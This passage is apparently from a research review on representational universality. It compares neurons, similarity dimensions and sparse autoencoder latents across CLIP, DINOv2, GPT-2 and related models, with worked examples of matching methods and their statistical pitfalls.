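A table of independent random numbers would also contain matches, meaning entries that are the highest in both their row and their column. With n neurons in each model, each entry shares its row and column with 2n − 2 others, so it has a 1 in 2n − 1 chance of being the highest. There are n² entries, so the expected number of matches is n²/(2n − 1). This is 1.8 for the example's three neurons per model, close to the two matches found there. For large n, it is about n/2, or half the neurons in each model. Real correlations are not independent, so this isn't a realistic estimate of how many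 matches arise by chance. Researchers need to measure that number with a null model, such as untrained networks or shuffled inputs.

### Single neurons or groups?

In 2015, Li and colleagues compared four copies of an image classifier, using correlations in three ways. One was to pair every neuron in one network with a different neuron in another, choosing the pairs with the highest total correlation. In the table above, the highest total is 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.20 = 1.75, so this method would pair the United Kingdom neuron with the guitar neuron. Matching only mutual nearest neighbours avoids such forced pairings by leaving some neurons out.

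The researchers also tried to predict each neuron's activation from a few neurons in the other network, which could reveal, for example, that B2 behaves like a combination of A2 and A3. Their third method looked for groups of neurons in one network that correspond to groups in the other. Gurnee and colleagues summarize the result as showing that networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual directions within them. Two networks may therefore represent the same features but divide them differently among their neurons.

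*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It searched two networks for groups of neurons that could reproduce each other's activations to within a chosen tolerance. Almost no single neuron or small group had such a counterpart, even in layers close to the input. Layers close to the output were similar as a whole, but the paper attributes this to both networks having to produce the same answers.

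The two results are less contradictory than they look, because reproducing a neuron is much harder than correlating with it. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 are clearly related, but each accounts for only 49% of the other's variation, since that share is the square of the correlation. They could easily be each other's closest match and still fail a strict test of reproduction.

### Rosetta neurons

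*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) matched neurons across eight models that differ in much more than their random starting weights. Five process images: a CLIP ResNet-50, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, and three models that learned from images without labels. The other three are GANs, an older type of image generator.

For each comparison, the researchers generated 1,600 images with a GAN and ran them through the image-processing models. They then correlated the neurons in those models with the neurons active in the GAN while it made the images. Two neurons counted as a pair if each was among the other's five closest matches, a slightly looser rule than the one above. A GAN neuron counted as shared by all the image-processing models only if it had a match in every one. Finally, the researchers merged neurons that seemed to represent the same thing.

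About 50 shared concepts typically remained for each set of images. For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, these concepts included the fish and a person's head, hand and shirt. Others were more basic, such as contours, shading and skin tone.

There is some evidence that the matched neurons are not only correlated but also useful for reconstructing and editing images. The researchers tried to make a GAN reproduce 5,000 real photos. When they also tried to make its neurons reproduce the activation patterns of the matching CLIP neurons, the score for pixel accuracy rose from 13.99 to 15.20 decibels. In another test, they removed the beer from a glass in an image by searching for GAN inputs that lowered the activation of one or two matched neurons.

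But neurons can also correlate because of context. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, matched neurons in two models still fired where the tongue would normally be. The neurons may detect the part of the face around a tongue, or they may both have learned to fire where a tongue is likely.

The study shows that CLIP shares some neurons with models trained without captions. It included only one CLIP model, so it doesn't show whether two CLIP models share more. Its images also came from GANs trained on ImageNet or on pictures of cats or horses. These images would have contained little to activate a neuron for Trump or Australia, so the method was very unlikely to match such a neuron across models even if every model had one.

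### Models that differ only in their random start

To find out how much chance matters, researchers need models with the same design and training data. Gurnee and colleagues had five such copies of GPT-2, a language model. They recorded the neurons' activations over 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) and looked for each neuron's best match in every other copy.

They also dealt with the problem of weak matches. For each neuron i, they calculated an excess correlation:

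excessᵢ = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

The random mixtures are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. If a neuron correlates almost as well with a mixture as with any single neuron, the match is little evidence about individual neurons. For instance, a neuron with a best correlation of 0.80 and a baseline of 0.25 has an excess of 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, but acknowledged that there is no principled threshold.

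In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed, compared with 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, and the researchers found the small GPT-2's higher figure rather surprising.

A GPT-2 neuron's best correlation was usually similar in all the other copies. The difference between the copy with the best match and the copy with the worst averaged 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for universal ones. Most GPT-2 neurons thus have a good match in every copy or in none. CLIP's United Kingdom neuron seems to be different, since it appears in only some models. But Goh and colleagues compared models of different sizes and used human labels, so the results may not be comparable.

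Universal neurons tend to be inactive most of the time but occasionally fire very strongly, as you would expect from a neuron that detects one fairly rare thing. The activations of other neurons look more like a normal distribution. When Gurnee and colleagues examined universal neurons individually, they could usually tell what each one did.

Nobody appears to have published the same experiment for CLIP. Without it, we can't tell how much of the variation among CLIP models comes from chance and how much from differences in size, design or data.

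### How does the number of shared neurons change with size?

Three of the four *Rosetta Neurons* researchers returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, led by Amil Dravid. It covers language models from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and vision models from about 80 million to 5 billion. The vision models include OpenCLIP and two families that learn from images alone, DINOv2 and Pixio.

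Dravid and colleagues matched each of these vision models with a diffusion model, a newer type of image generator, of roughly the same size. They compared neurons from the MLP blocks of every layer, using 50,000 generated images spread evenly over the ImageNet categories, and kept only pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match. For some comparisons, they required a neuron in the diffusion model to match one in OpenCLIP and another in DINOv2 or Pixio. They did not match one CLIP model with another.

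The number of shared neurons grew with size according to a power law:

R = c · nᵅ

Here R is the number of shared neurons, n is the average number of neurons in the two models, and c is a constant that depends on the models. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both vision and language models. Larger models therefore share more neurons, but because α is below 1, the shared neurons make up a smaller fraction of the total.

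With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has 10⁰·⁶ ≈ 4 times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls to about 40% of what it was. For example, if 2,000 of a small model's 40,000 neurons were shared, about 8,000 of a larger model's 400,000 would be shared, and the fraction would fall from 5% to 2%. The vision models in the study range from 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, about a 15-fold difference.

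| Exponent | Increase in shared neurons, 10 times the size | Shared fraction compared with before | Increase in shared neurons, 15 times the size | Shared fraction compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% | 3.9 times | 26% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times | 40% | 5.1 times | 34% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times | 50% | 6.7 times | 44% |

These percentages describe only the relative decline. Dravid and colleagues plot the number of matches for each OpenCLIP model, but they don't list the numbers or say what fraction of the model's neurons the matches represent. The 5% in the example is invented.

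### Are the matches real?

Dravid and colleagues checked the result with two null models. Untrained networks produced only a few matches, and the number did not grow steadily with their size. The researchers also shuffled the activations of one trained model in each pair, so they correlated its response to one part of an image with the other model's response to something unrelated. This left roughly 20 to 100 matches, again with no steady growth. Most of the original matches must therefore depend on both models responding to the same content.

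The shuffled result is far below half of all neurons, which is what independent random correlations would give. This is probably because many neurons in one model share the same nearest neighbour in the other, and only one of them can be that neighbour's closest match.

The choice of images made a modest difference. Matching an OpenCLIP model with a DINOv2 model doesn't require a generator, so the researchers could compare real photos with generated images. The generated images gave about 93% as many matches as the real photos, and about 80% of all the matches found with either kind of image appeared with both. The number of matches levelled off by 50,000 images, so adding more images of the same kind would probably change little.

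Loosening the matching rule produced more pairs but left the exponents in a similar range, so the power law depends less on the rule than the count of shared neurons does.

However, matches did not increase steadily with model size in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Its training includes an extra constraint that keeps some internal patterns similar to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how features are arranged among neurons, but they did not train a version without it to check.

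There is also some reason for caution about OpenCLIP's curve. It has only five points, and model size is not the only thing that changes along it. The diffusion models come from one family for the three smallest sizes and from a different family for each of the two largest. The largest OpenCLIP model also belongs to a different line, EVA-02. The language models provide a cleaner comparison in this respect, because the different sizes within a family such as Pythia had the same training data.

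### Why would the shared fraction shrink?

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a mathematical model in which features compete for neurons. The model assumes that a network has more features than neurons and must store many of them in superposition. The features have a fixed order of importance, and the importance of the feature at rank r is proportional to 1/rᵝ, where β is greater than 1. A few features therefore reduce the loss a lot, and a long tail of others reduce it less.

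Each feature has an isolation score sᵣ. This compares how much of the variation in its most dedicated neuron comes from the feature itself with how much comes from everything else. A score of 3 means that the feature contributes three times as much as everything else combined. The network is supposed to choose the scores that maximize

Σᵣ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

where wᵣ is the feature's importance, N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that there are diminishing returns. Raising a score from 0 to 1 is worth as much as raising it from 1 to 3. The limit on the total means that the network can't isolate every feature.

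At the best solution, a little more isolation must be equally valuable for every feature that has any. The value of adding to sᵣ is wᵣ/(1 + sᵣ), so this has to be the same for all of them. It follows that

sᵣ = (r₀/r)ᵝ − 1

for features up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero for the rest. For example, take β = 2 and compare a network whose cutoff is 100 with one whose cutoff is 200:

| Feature's rank | Score with a cutoff of 100 | Score with a cutoff of 200 |
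|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
| 50 | 3 | 15 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two models can match a feature only if its score is at least 3. The smaller network then has 50 matchable features and the larger one has 100, but adding up the scores shows that the larger network needs about four times as many neurons. The number of shared neurons therefore grows as N to the power 1/2, or 1/β in general. It grows more slowly than the total because the features that were already isolated also become much cleaner.

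The mathematical model also connects isolation to correlation. If a feature has scores s and s′ in two models, and the other contents of the two neurons are unrelated, the neurons' correlation is

1 / √((1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′))

This is 0.75 when the score is 3 in both models, and 0.99 when the score is 99 in both. A neuron that mixes many features is harder to match because another model will probably mix different ones.

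This is a plausible account of why universality is partial, but it assumes that separately trained models have the same features in nearly the same order of importance, and differ only in how they pack the less important ones. It also doesn't predict the exponent, since nobody measured β independently. The observed exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. Dravid and colleagues reproduced the predicted growth in simulations, but they built these on the same assumptions. The simulations therefore show that the matching method can recover the predicted pattern, but they don't show that real networks work this way.

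The account also suggests another reason why only some CLIP models have a United Kingdom neuron. The feature may be close to the cutoff. If so, larger models should have the neuron more often than smaller ones. Under the supercategory explanation, even models of the same size should differ in whether they have it. Comparing several CLIP models at each of a few sizes would be enough to test these predictions.

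### Are shared neurons easier to understand?

If the capacity model is right, shared neurons should become more selective as models grow, while the others remain mixtures. Dravid and colleagues tested this in OpenCLIP by having GPT-5.4 judge whether a single visual feature explained the 20 images that most activated each neuron. For each model size, they used five sets of 100 shared neurons and five sets of 100 others.

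In larger models, a higher percentage of shared neurons passed and a lower percentage of other neurons did. The same happened in DINOv2 and the diffusion models. Showing more images lowered the scores for both groups, but the gap between them stayed about the same.

To check GPT-5.4's judgment, the researchers had it predict which of ten new images would strongly activate a neuron. Five did, and the other five came from the half of the dataset that activated the neuron least. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that it could usually identify something about what the neuron responds to, although telling strong activations from weak ones is easier than determining exactly what a neuron does and doesn't respond to.

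Some of the gap between shared and other neurons probably comes from the matching method. A neuron that responds to one distinctive thing is easier to match than one that responds weakly to many, so matching tends to pick out selective neurons. This alone doesn't explain why the gap is wider in larger models.

In the language models, a shared neuron can be very selective. Dravid and colleagues used one such neuron from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from code in six programming languages, and it scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A neuron from the same layer that also responded to JavaScript, but had no match in the other model, scored 0.09, while random selection scored 0.06. This compares only two neurons, so the typical difference may be much smaller.

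In larger language models, shared neurons also responded more often to specialized material such as code and mathematics. Larger CLIP models might likewise share neurons for rarer people and places, but the study did not test this. Its images covered ImageNet categories, which are mostly objects, so it had the same difficulty with these neurons as the earlier work on GANs.

### What does matching miss?

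A lack of matches doesn't mean that two models have different features. Suppose one CLIP model has a United Kingdom neuron, while another spreads the same feature over 100 neurons. Each of the 100 has a correlation of only 0.1 with the United Kingdom neuron, because it mostly responds to other things. Comparing neurons one by one would therefore find no match. But if those other things are unrelated, their effects largely cancel out when the 100 activations are added together, and the total has a correlation of 0.71 with the United Kingdom neuron. A carefully weighted sum could have an even higher correlation.

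Larger models may therefore have more similar representations even though they share a smaller fraction of their neurons. Dravid and colleagues don't claim to have mapped everything that models share, and note that some of it may lie in attention heads or in directions across many neurons. Finding it requires methods that compare groups of neurons or compare which images each model represents as similar.

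## What kinds of visual content do models share, and what stays particular to one?

Researchers can compare which images each model represents as similar, instead of matching neurons. Mahner and colleagues did this for 162 vision models, including seven CLIP vision transformers that differ only in training data, then asked people to describe what the models had in common.

### How to compare models without matching neurons

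The researchers used 22,248 photographs from THINGS, a database of object images, with 12 photographs for each of 1,854 categories. For each model, they:

1. Recorded the vector for every photograph in the next-to-last layer.
2. Calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their vectors. Identical vectors score 1 and distant ones score close to 0. The researchers tuned σ for each model, usually to 0.4 or 0.5 times the median distance.
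3. Searched for 50 dimensions that would reproduce this table of similarities. Each dimension gives every photograph a loading of zero or more.
4. Paired each dimension with exactly one dimension in every other model, choosing the pairs with the highest total agreement.
5. Corrected the agreement for chance and averaged it over the other models.

In step 3, the similarity of two photographs should roughly equal the sum, over all dimensions, of the products of their loadings. Nobody chooses in advance what each dimension concerns. Suppose one concerns animals and another the outdoors, and a dog has loadings of 0.9 and 0.2, a cat 0.8 and 0.5, and a parked car 0 and 0.6. The similarity of the dog and the cat is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, while the similarity of the dog and the car is 0.12.

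Every dimension is a list of loadings for the same photographs, so it is easy to compare dimensions from very different models. But loadings can't be negative, so even unrelated dimensions overlap a little. To measure this overlap, the researchers shuffled the photographs in the other model 1,000 times and found the level a that only 5% of shuffles exceeded. The universality score of a dimension is

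U = (1/161) Σ max(0, (s − a)/(1 − a))

where the sum runs over the 161 other models, and s is the squared cosine similarity between the dimension's loadings and those of its partner. If s is 0.6 and a is 0.2, for example, that model contributes 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 to the sum.

The score is an average, so different patterns can produce the same value. A score of 0.3 could come from a perfect match in 30% of models and no match in the rest, or from a partial match in every model.

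### Which dimensions recur?

The 8,100 dimensions had scores from almost 0 to 0.54. When the researchers repeated step 3 on the same model from different random starting points, the median agreement was 0.84. The most universal dimension reached 64% of that ceiling, which is generous because the researchers did not retrain the models. In 80% of models, at least one dimension scored in the top quarter and at least one in the bottom quarter.

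The researchers also calculated scores for dimensions that no training had shaped:

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Each other | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Raw pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Each other | 0.223 |

In the last row, untrained networks agree with each other about as much as trained ones do, presumably because they all process the same photographs in somewhat similar ways. Agreement between models is therefore not enough to show that they learned something. Untrained networks hardly match trained ones, which is better evidence of learning because it means training must replace one set of shared dimensions with another.

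To find out what the dimensions contain, Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 photographs that loaded highest on each dimension, with at most one per category. People said whether the photographs shared an object or concept (semantic), an appearance such as a colour or texture (visual), both, or neither. After excluding people who failed an attention check, 432 participants remained, who had rated 1,059 representative dimensions.

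Participants found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Among the most universal dimensions, 80% were semantic or mixed. The share of purely visual dimensions was about the same at every level of universality.

More universal dimensions also matched object categories more closely. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation in loadings was between categories, so photographs of the same kind of object tended to have similar loadings. In the least universal tenth, the share was about 29%, still well above the roughly 8% expected from random loadings.

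"Uninterpretable" means only that people saw no pattern in 64 photographs. Raters agreed with the majority label 65% of the time. When they disagreed about a visual dimension, they most often chose "neither", so some "uninterpretable" dimensions may represent textures or shapes that are hard to notice. However, a test without human raters gave a similar result. Universality correlated at 0.62 to 0.68 with how well the meanings of the category names predicted a dimension's loadings, and at about zero with how well simple image statistics predicted them.

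These findings apply to the end of the network. In an early layer, raters labelled only 3% of dimensions semantic and 14% mixed. More universal dimensions were still easier to interpret there, but the link between universality and semantic content was weaker.

Mahner and colleagues suggest that different models arrive at these dimensions because they reflect the visual world, which would also have shaped animal vision. When people picked the odd one out of three objects, the more universal half of a model's dimensions correctly predicted 42% of their choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The more universal half also better predicted activity in a part of the macaque brain involved in recognizing objects. In a more direct test, nine models received extra training to match human similarity judgments, and universality rose in eight of them.

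### Are shared dimensions more important?

Dimensions that are particular to one model contribute about as much to its similarity structure as widely shared ones. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the other 49 reproduced the model's table of similarities. This loss had almost no correlation with universality (0.01 across all dimensions, with a median of 0.08 within a model). An account of a model that covers only its shared, easily named content would therefore leave out much of the model's similarity structure.

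This doesn't show how much each dimension affects a model's answers. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) measured how much each concept mattered to the predictions of models trained on ImageNet. When two models were compared, most concepts in one had a fairly close counterpart in the other, with similarity typically above 0.6. But some models had highly important concepts with no close counterpart. Concepts of medium similarity and medium importance accounted for most of the differences between models.

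### How alike are different CLIP models?

Mahner and colleagues also averaged the scores of each model's 50 dimensions into one score per model. Neither model size nor ImageNet accuracy predicted this score, with correlations of 0.08 and −0.04. Very narrow training may lower it. A model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while models of the same design trained on varied object photographs scored 0.102 and 0.106.

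The seven CLIP models are all ViT-L/14s with the same training objective. One is OpenAI's original, and the others learned from six public or reconstructed web datasets, including LAION-2B. Fewer than 1 in 100 random sets of seven models would have had scores that varied as little as the scores of these seven.

The random sets mixed CLIP models with classifiers and with networks trained to remove noise from images, so they differed in design and objective as well as data. The comparison therefore shows only that changing the data matters less than changing all three at once. The datasets are also not fully independent, because OpenAI's CLIP models were used to filter LAION-2B.

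More importantly, two models with similar scores may have different dimensions. Suppose the animal dimensions of one CLIP model recur widely and its food dimensions do not, while the opposite is true of another. Both models could score 0.2 even if they had little in common with each other. To find out, researchers would need to measure agreement within each of the 21 pairs of these seven models. The paper reports only each model's agreement with the whole set, but Mahner and colleagues published the loadings for every model, so the pairwise agreement would be fairly easy to calculate.

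A second comparison examined the effect of captions, using nine vision transformers trained on the same 15 million captioned photographs. Some learned to match images to captions, as CLIP does, some learned from the images alone, and some did both. The CLIP models had lower universality scores than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43 after correction for multiple comparisons, about 0.09 before). The estimated effect was sizeable, and with only nine models, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

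The 50 dimensions of everyday objects are too coarse to include a separate one for Donald Trump or the United Kingdom. The method also assumes that features add up and never cancel out, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't recover features stored in superposition.

Looking for specific differences in content can be more informative than comparing scores. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) compared CLIP with a version trained further on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Only the further-trained model had clearly separate concepts for two species of maple.

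### Are models becoming more alike?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. Their evidence included comparisons between vision and language models, which seemed to become more similar as they became more capable.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common measures of similarity can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. One such measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models' whole tables of similarities between images. If both models produced vectors of d random numbers for n images, their CKA would be roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 images, unrelated vectors would score about 0.2 if each had 256 numbers, and about 0.8 if each had 4,096. Real vectors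 vary more in some directions than in others, which makes the effect smaller, but wider models still tend to score higher by chance.

A second problem is that deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers give 2,304.

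Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling which inputs correspond across the two models. They repeated the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and found the level τ that only 5% of shuffles exceeded. The corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if that is negative. If the best pair of layers had a CKA of 0.5 and τ was 0.4, the corrected score would be 0.17. Mahner and colleagues applied the same correction to each pair of dimensions.

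They then repeated the earlier comparison with 1,024 images and their captions, using 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The vision models included CLIP. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. After the correction, CKA did not increase systematically with model size.

With a different measure, the correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. For each image and its caption, this measure finds the ten nearest neighbours in each model and calculates the share that the models have in common. The share expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, regardless of how long the vectors are. The models did not agree on how far apart neighbouring items are, so Gröger and colleagues proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge only on which things are near each other.

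They describe this as a refinement of the original claim. Models with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point by ranking criteria for agreement from weak to strong. In that ranking, the Platonic hypothesis is about one of the strongest kinds of agreement, but the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, one of the weakest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that correlation between two models doesn't establish that they represent the same thing in the world. A stronger version of the hypothesis would therefore also have to cover how models use their representations in tasks.

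Mahner and colleagues describe every model by 50 dimensions from a single layer, which largely avoids the problems of width and depth. They found that larger models are not more universal, which fits the corrected CKA result and doesn't contradict the result for neighbours, because that result measures something else. Neither study tests whether two CLIP models become more alike as they grow, since Gröger and colleagues compared vision models with language models, and Mahner and colleagues compared each model with a very mixed set.

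### Can the same behaviour come from different internals?

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) present an extreme case in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They studied small networks that take a pixel's position and output its colour, so running a network on every position draws a single picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved such pictures gradually, without a fixed target. The researchers then trained a second network, using standard methods, to draw the same skull.

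In a network this simple, researchers can draw each neuron's activation at every position as a picture and see everything the neuron does. The two networks produced the same skull from very different parts. The evolved network had an orderly structure that kept different aspects of the picture separate. The trained network split related information among several neurons and mixed it with unrelated information.

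The example proves that two networks can produce identical outputs for every possible input without having similar internals, but it doesn't show how often this happens in large models. The two skull networks came from very different search processes, whereas CLIP models all learn by gradient descent on similar tasks, which may make their internals more alike. Kumar and colleagues call their setting a toy domain and present their conclusions about large models as a hypothesis.

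### What does CLIP contain that image-only models lack?

The clearest candidates for content particular to one model are concepts whose examples look nothing alike. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on a CLIP model and on the image-only DINOv2. One CLIP latent responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responds to the Brandenburg Gate, German football shirts and Oktoberfest. A third responds to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes.

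The researchers then looked for the same concepts in DINOv2. One of its latents fired on the Brazilian images, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly were of lamps. The latent closest to the accident latent missed some of the examples. DINOv2 had latents for particular visual signs of an accident, such as crumpled metal, but none that fired on accidents in both photographs and cartoons.

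Stevens and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's captions, which can link images that share a meaning but not an appearance. This explanation is plausible and fits the region neurons that Goh and colleagues found in 2021. But the evidence is a few examples that the researchers inspected by hand. DINOv2 might represent Brazil across several latents, or its SAE might have missed the concept. The two models also learned from different images, so DINOv2 may have had less opportunity to learn about Brazil.

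Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this last difference in *Data or Language Supervision*. They trained a CLIP model and a DINO model (the predecessor of DINOv2) with the same design on the same 10 million images, but gave only CLIP the captions. Simple classifiers trained on top of the two models were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. But on a test of telling car models apart, CLIP reached 74.7% and DINO only 54.1%.

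The researchers compared CLIP and DINO by picking out pairs of images with a similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. The pairs that only CLIP represented as similar tended to share a type of object or written text, even when their styles differed, while those that only DINO represented as similar tended to share colours or a visual style. The researchers also built a chatbot on each model. The CLIP chatbot correctly answered 47.5% of questions about text in images, compared with 40.0% for the DINO chatbot, but their results on most other tasks were close.

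This is better evidence that captions change what a model represents, because the images were the same. But it comes from one pair of fairly small training runs, and it concerns whole image vectors rather than individual features, so it doesn't confirm that captions produce a Brazil feature. It is also compatible with the comparison of nine models above, because models trained with and without captions could have dimensions that are equally universal on average but represent different things.

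Image-only models also have concepts of their own. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which trained one SAE on several models together, found concepts for depth, perspective and geometry that fired only for DINOv2. Concepts specific to SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, fired for both an object and its printed name.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined DINOv2 in more detail with an SAE of 32,000 latents. Some latents respond to the boundaries of objects, and others to three kinds of depth cue. Another group, the "elsewhere" latents, fires everywhere in an image except on a particular object, and helps classifiers recognize that object. These latents would be easy to mislabel because they activate on parts of the image that don't contain the object. The results concern DINOv2 alone, so it is unclear whether CLIP has such latents too.

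## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features each time?

Much of the evidence that one model has a feature and another lacks it comes from SAEs. For example, Stevens and colleagues found a latent for Brazil in CLIP and no clean equivalent in DINOv2, but a second SAE trained on DINOv2 might have had one. If two SAEs trained on the same activations contain different latents, the difference comes from the SAEs rather than the model.

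SAEs can differ in this way because training starts from random weights and improves them step by step. Many sets of latents can't be improved by any small change, and the starting weights affect which set training reaches. Suppose a San Francisco latent appears in 40% of training runs on either model. If a researcher trains one SAE on each of two models, the latent will appear in exactly one of the SAEs 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, even if both models represent the city equally well.

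### Training the same SAE twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how large this effect is in language models. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M. The training text and its order were the same for both SAEs, and only the seed, the number that sets the random starting weights, differed.

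The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to work out which ones correspond. They:

1. Calculated the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one SAE and every decoder direction in the other.
2. Paired each latent with exactly one latent in the other SAE, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity.
3. Did the same with the encoder weights.
4. Counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

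Only 42% of the latents were shared. The cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is far above chance, since the closest of 32,768 random directions in this layer would typically reach only about 0.15. But it is also fairly lenient, because two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 45° apart.

Larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents. The fraction was 30% for SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 latents each. Training for longer increased the overlap, while letting more latents fire at once reduced it. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs of the smaller model, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

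Many of these unshared latents seem meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automatic test. The latent matched with it had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. A single SAE therefore probably misses many features that people could understand.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each latent reappears. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but the latents fell largely into two groups. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match.

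The share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%, even after training on 10 billion tokens. SAEs with a sparsity penalty were much more consistent than top-k SAEs, with only 0.3% of latents unstable at a similar sparsity, but they accounted for 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for top-k SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also found SAEs with a sparsity penalty more consistent.

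The unstable latents mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents to compensate. Doing so still harmed the predictions less than switching off the stable ones. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial things such as word fragments.

### Which latents recur in vision-language models?

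Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on the output vectors of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, using photographs and captions. They reported the seed test for SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, but not for CLIP itself. They trained five SAEs with 4,096 latents each and matched the latents one to one. The matched pairs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.16.

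A small group of latents matches much more closely than the rest. The researchers calculated each latent's energy, its average activation over the dataset. The 512 latents with the most energy accounted for about 99% of the total, and when the researchers compared only these, the average similarity rose to 0.92. The overall average comes from the best matching of all 4,096 latents. A matching that keeps these 512 pairs can't score higher than that, so its remaining 3,584 pairs can average at most about 0.05.

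Energy depends on how often a latent fires and how strongly. A latent that fires on half of all inputs at a strength of 0.1 has an energy of 0.05, while one that fires on one input in 1,000 at a strength of 5 has an energy of 0.005. Latents for common things, such as "red" or "two women", tend to recur, but rare latents often don't, even when they make sense, like the ones Papadimitriou and colleagues mention for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts.

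This is a problem for research into unexpected and missing features, because many of the interesting ones are rare. A San Francisco latent, for example, would probably be one of the rare ones, like those for yaks.

A second test, which did include CLIP, varied the ratio of images to captions from 5:1 to 1:5. Adding more images produced more latents that respond to images, but the latents with the most energy stayed in similar places on a two-dimensional map of all the directions. This suggests that CLIP's common latents are also fairly stable, though a map is weaker evidence than matching the latents one by one, and the test varied the data rather than the seed.

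The same study describes how an SAE can also make CLIP appear to separate images from captions more than it does. Almost all of the energy belonged to latents that fire only for images or only for captions, yet many latents had directions that barely distinguish the two. This can happen because the SAE keeps only the strongest latents. If captions give slightly higher values along a direction, its latent may fire only for captions, even when CLIP also represents the same thing in images.

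Comparing SAEs from different CLIP models is harder still, because the models may differ as well as the SAEs. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) compares the kinds of latents in a ViT-B/16 and two versions of ViT-L/14. It crops each image twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and measures how far each latent's activation moves within the shared area. In all three models, most latents stay in place, which suggests that they respond to local details. A smaller group moves around and seems to reflect the image as a whole. The models have a similar mix of latents, but they could still share few individual features.

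### Do latents that look alike have the same effect?

Two latents can have nearly the same direction but fire on different parts of an image. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, November 2026) therefore tested whether removing a latent has the same effect on the model as removing its match from another SAE. The study covered SigLIP and two layers of DINOv2, but not CLIP.

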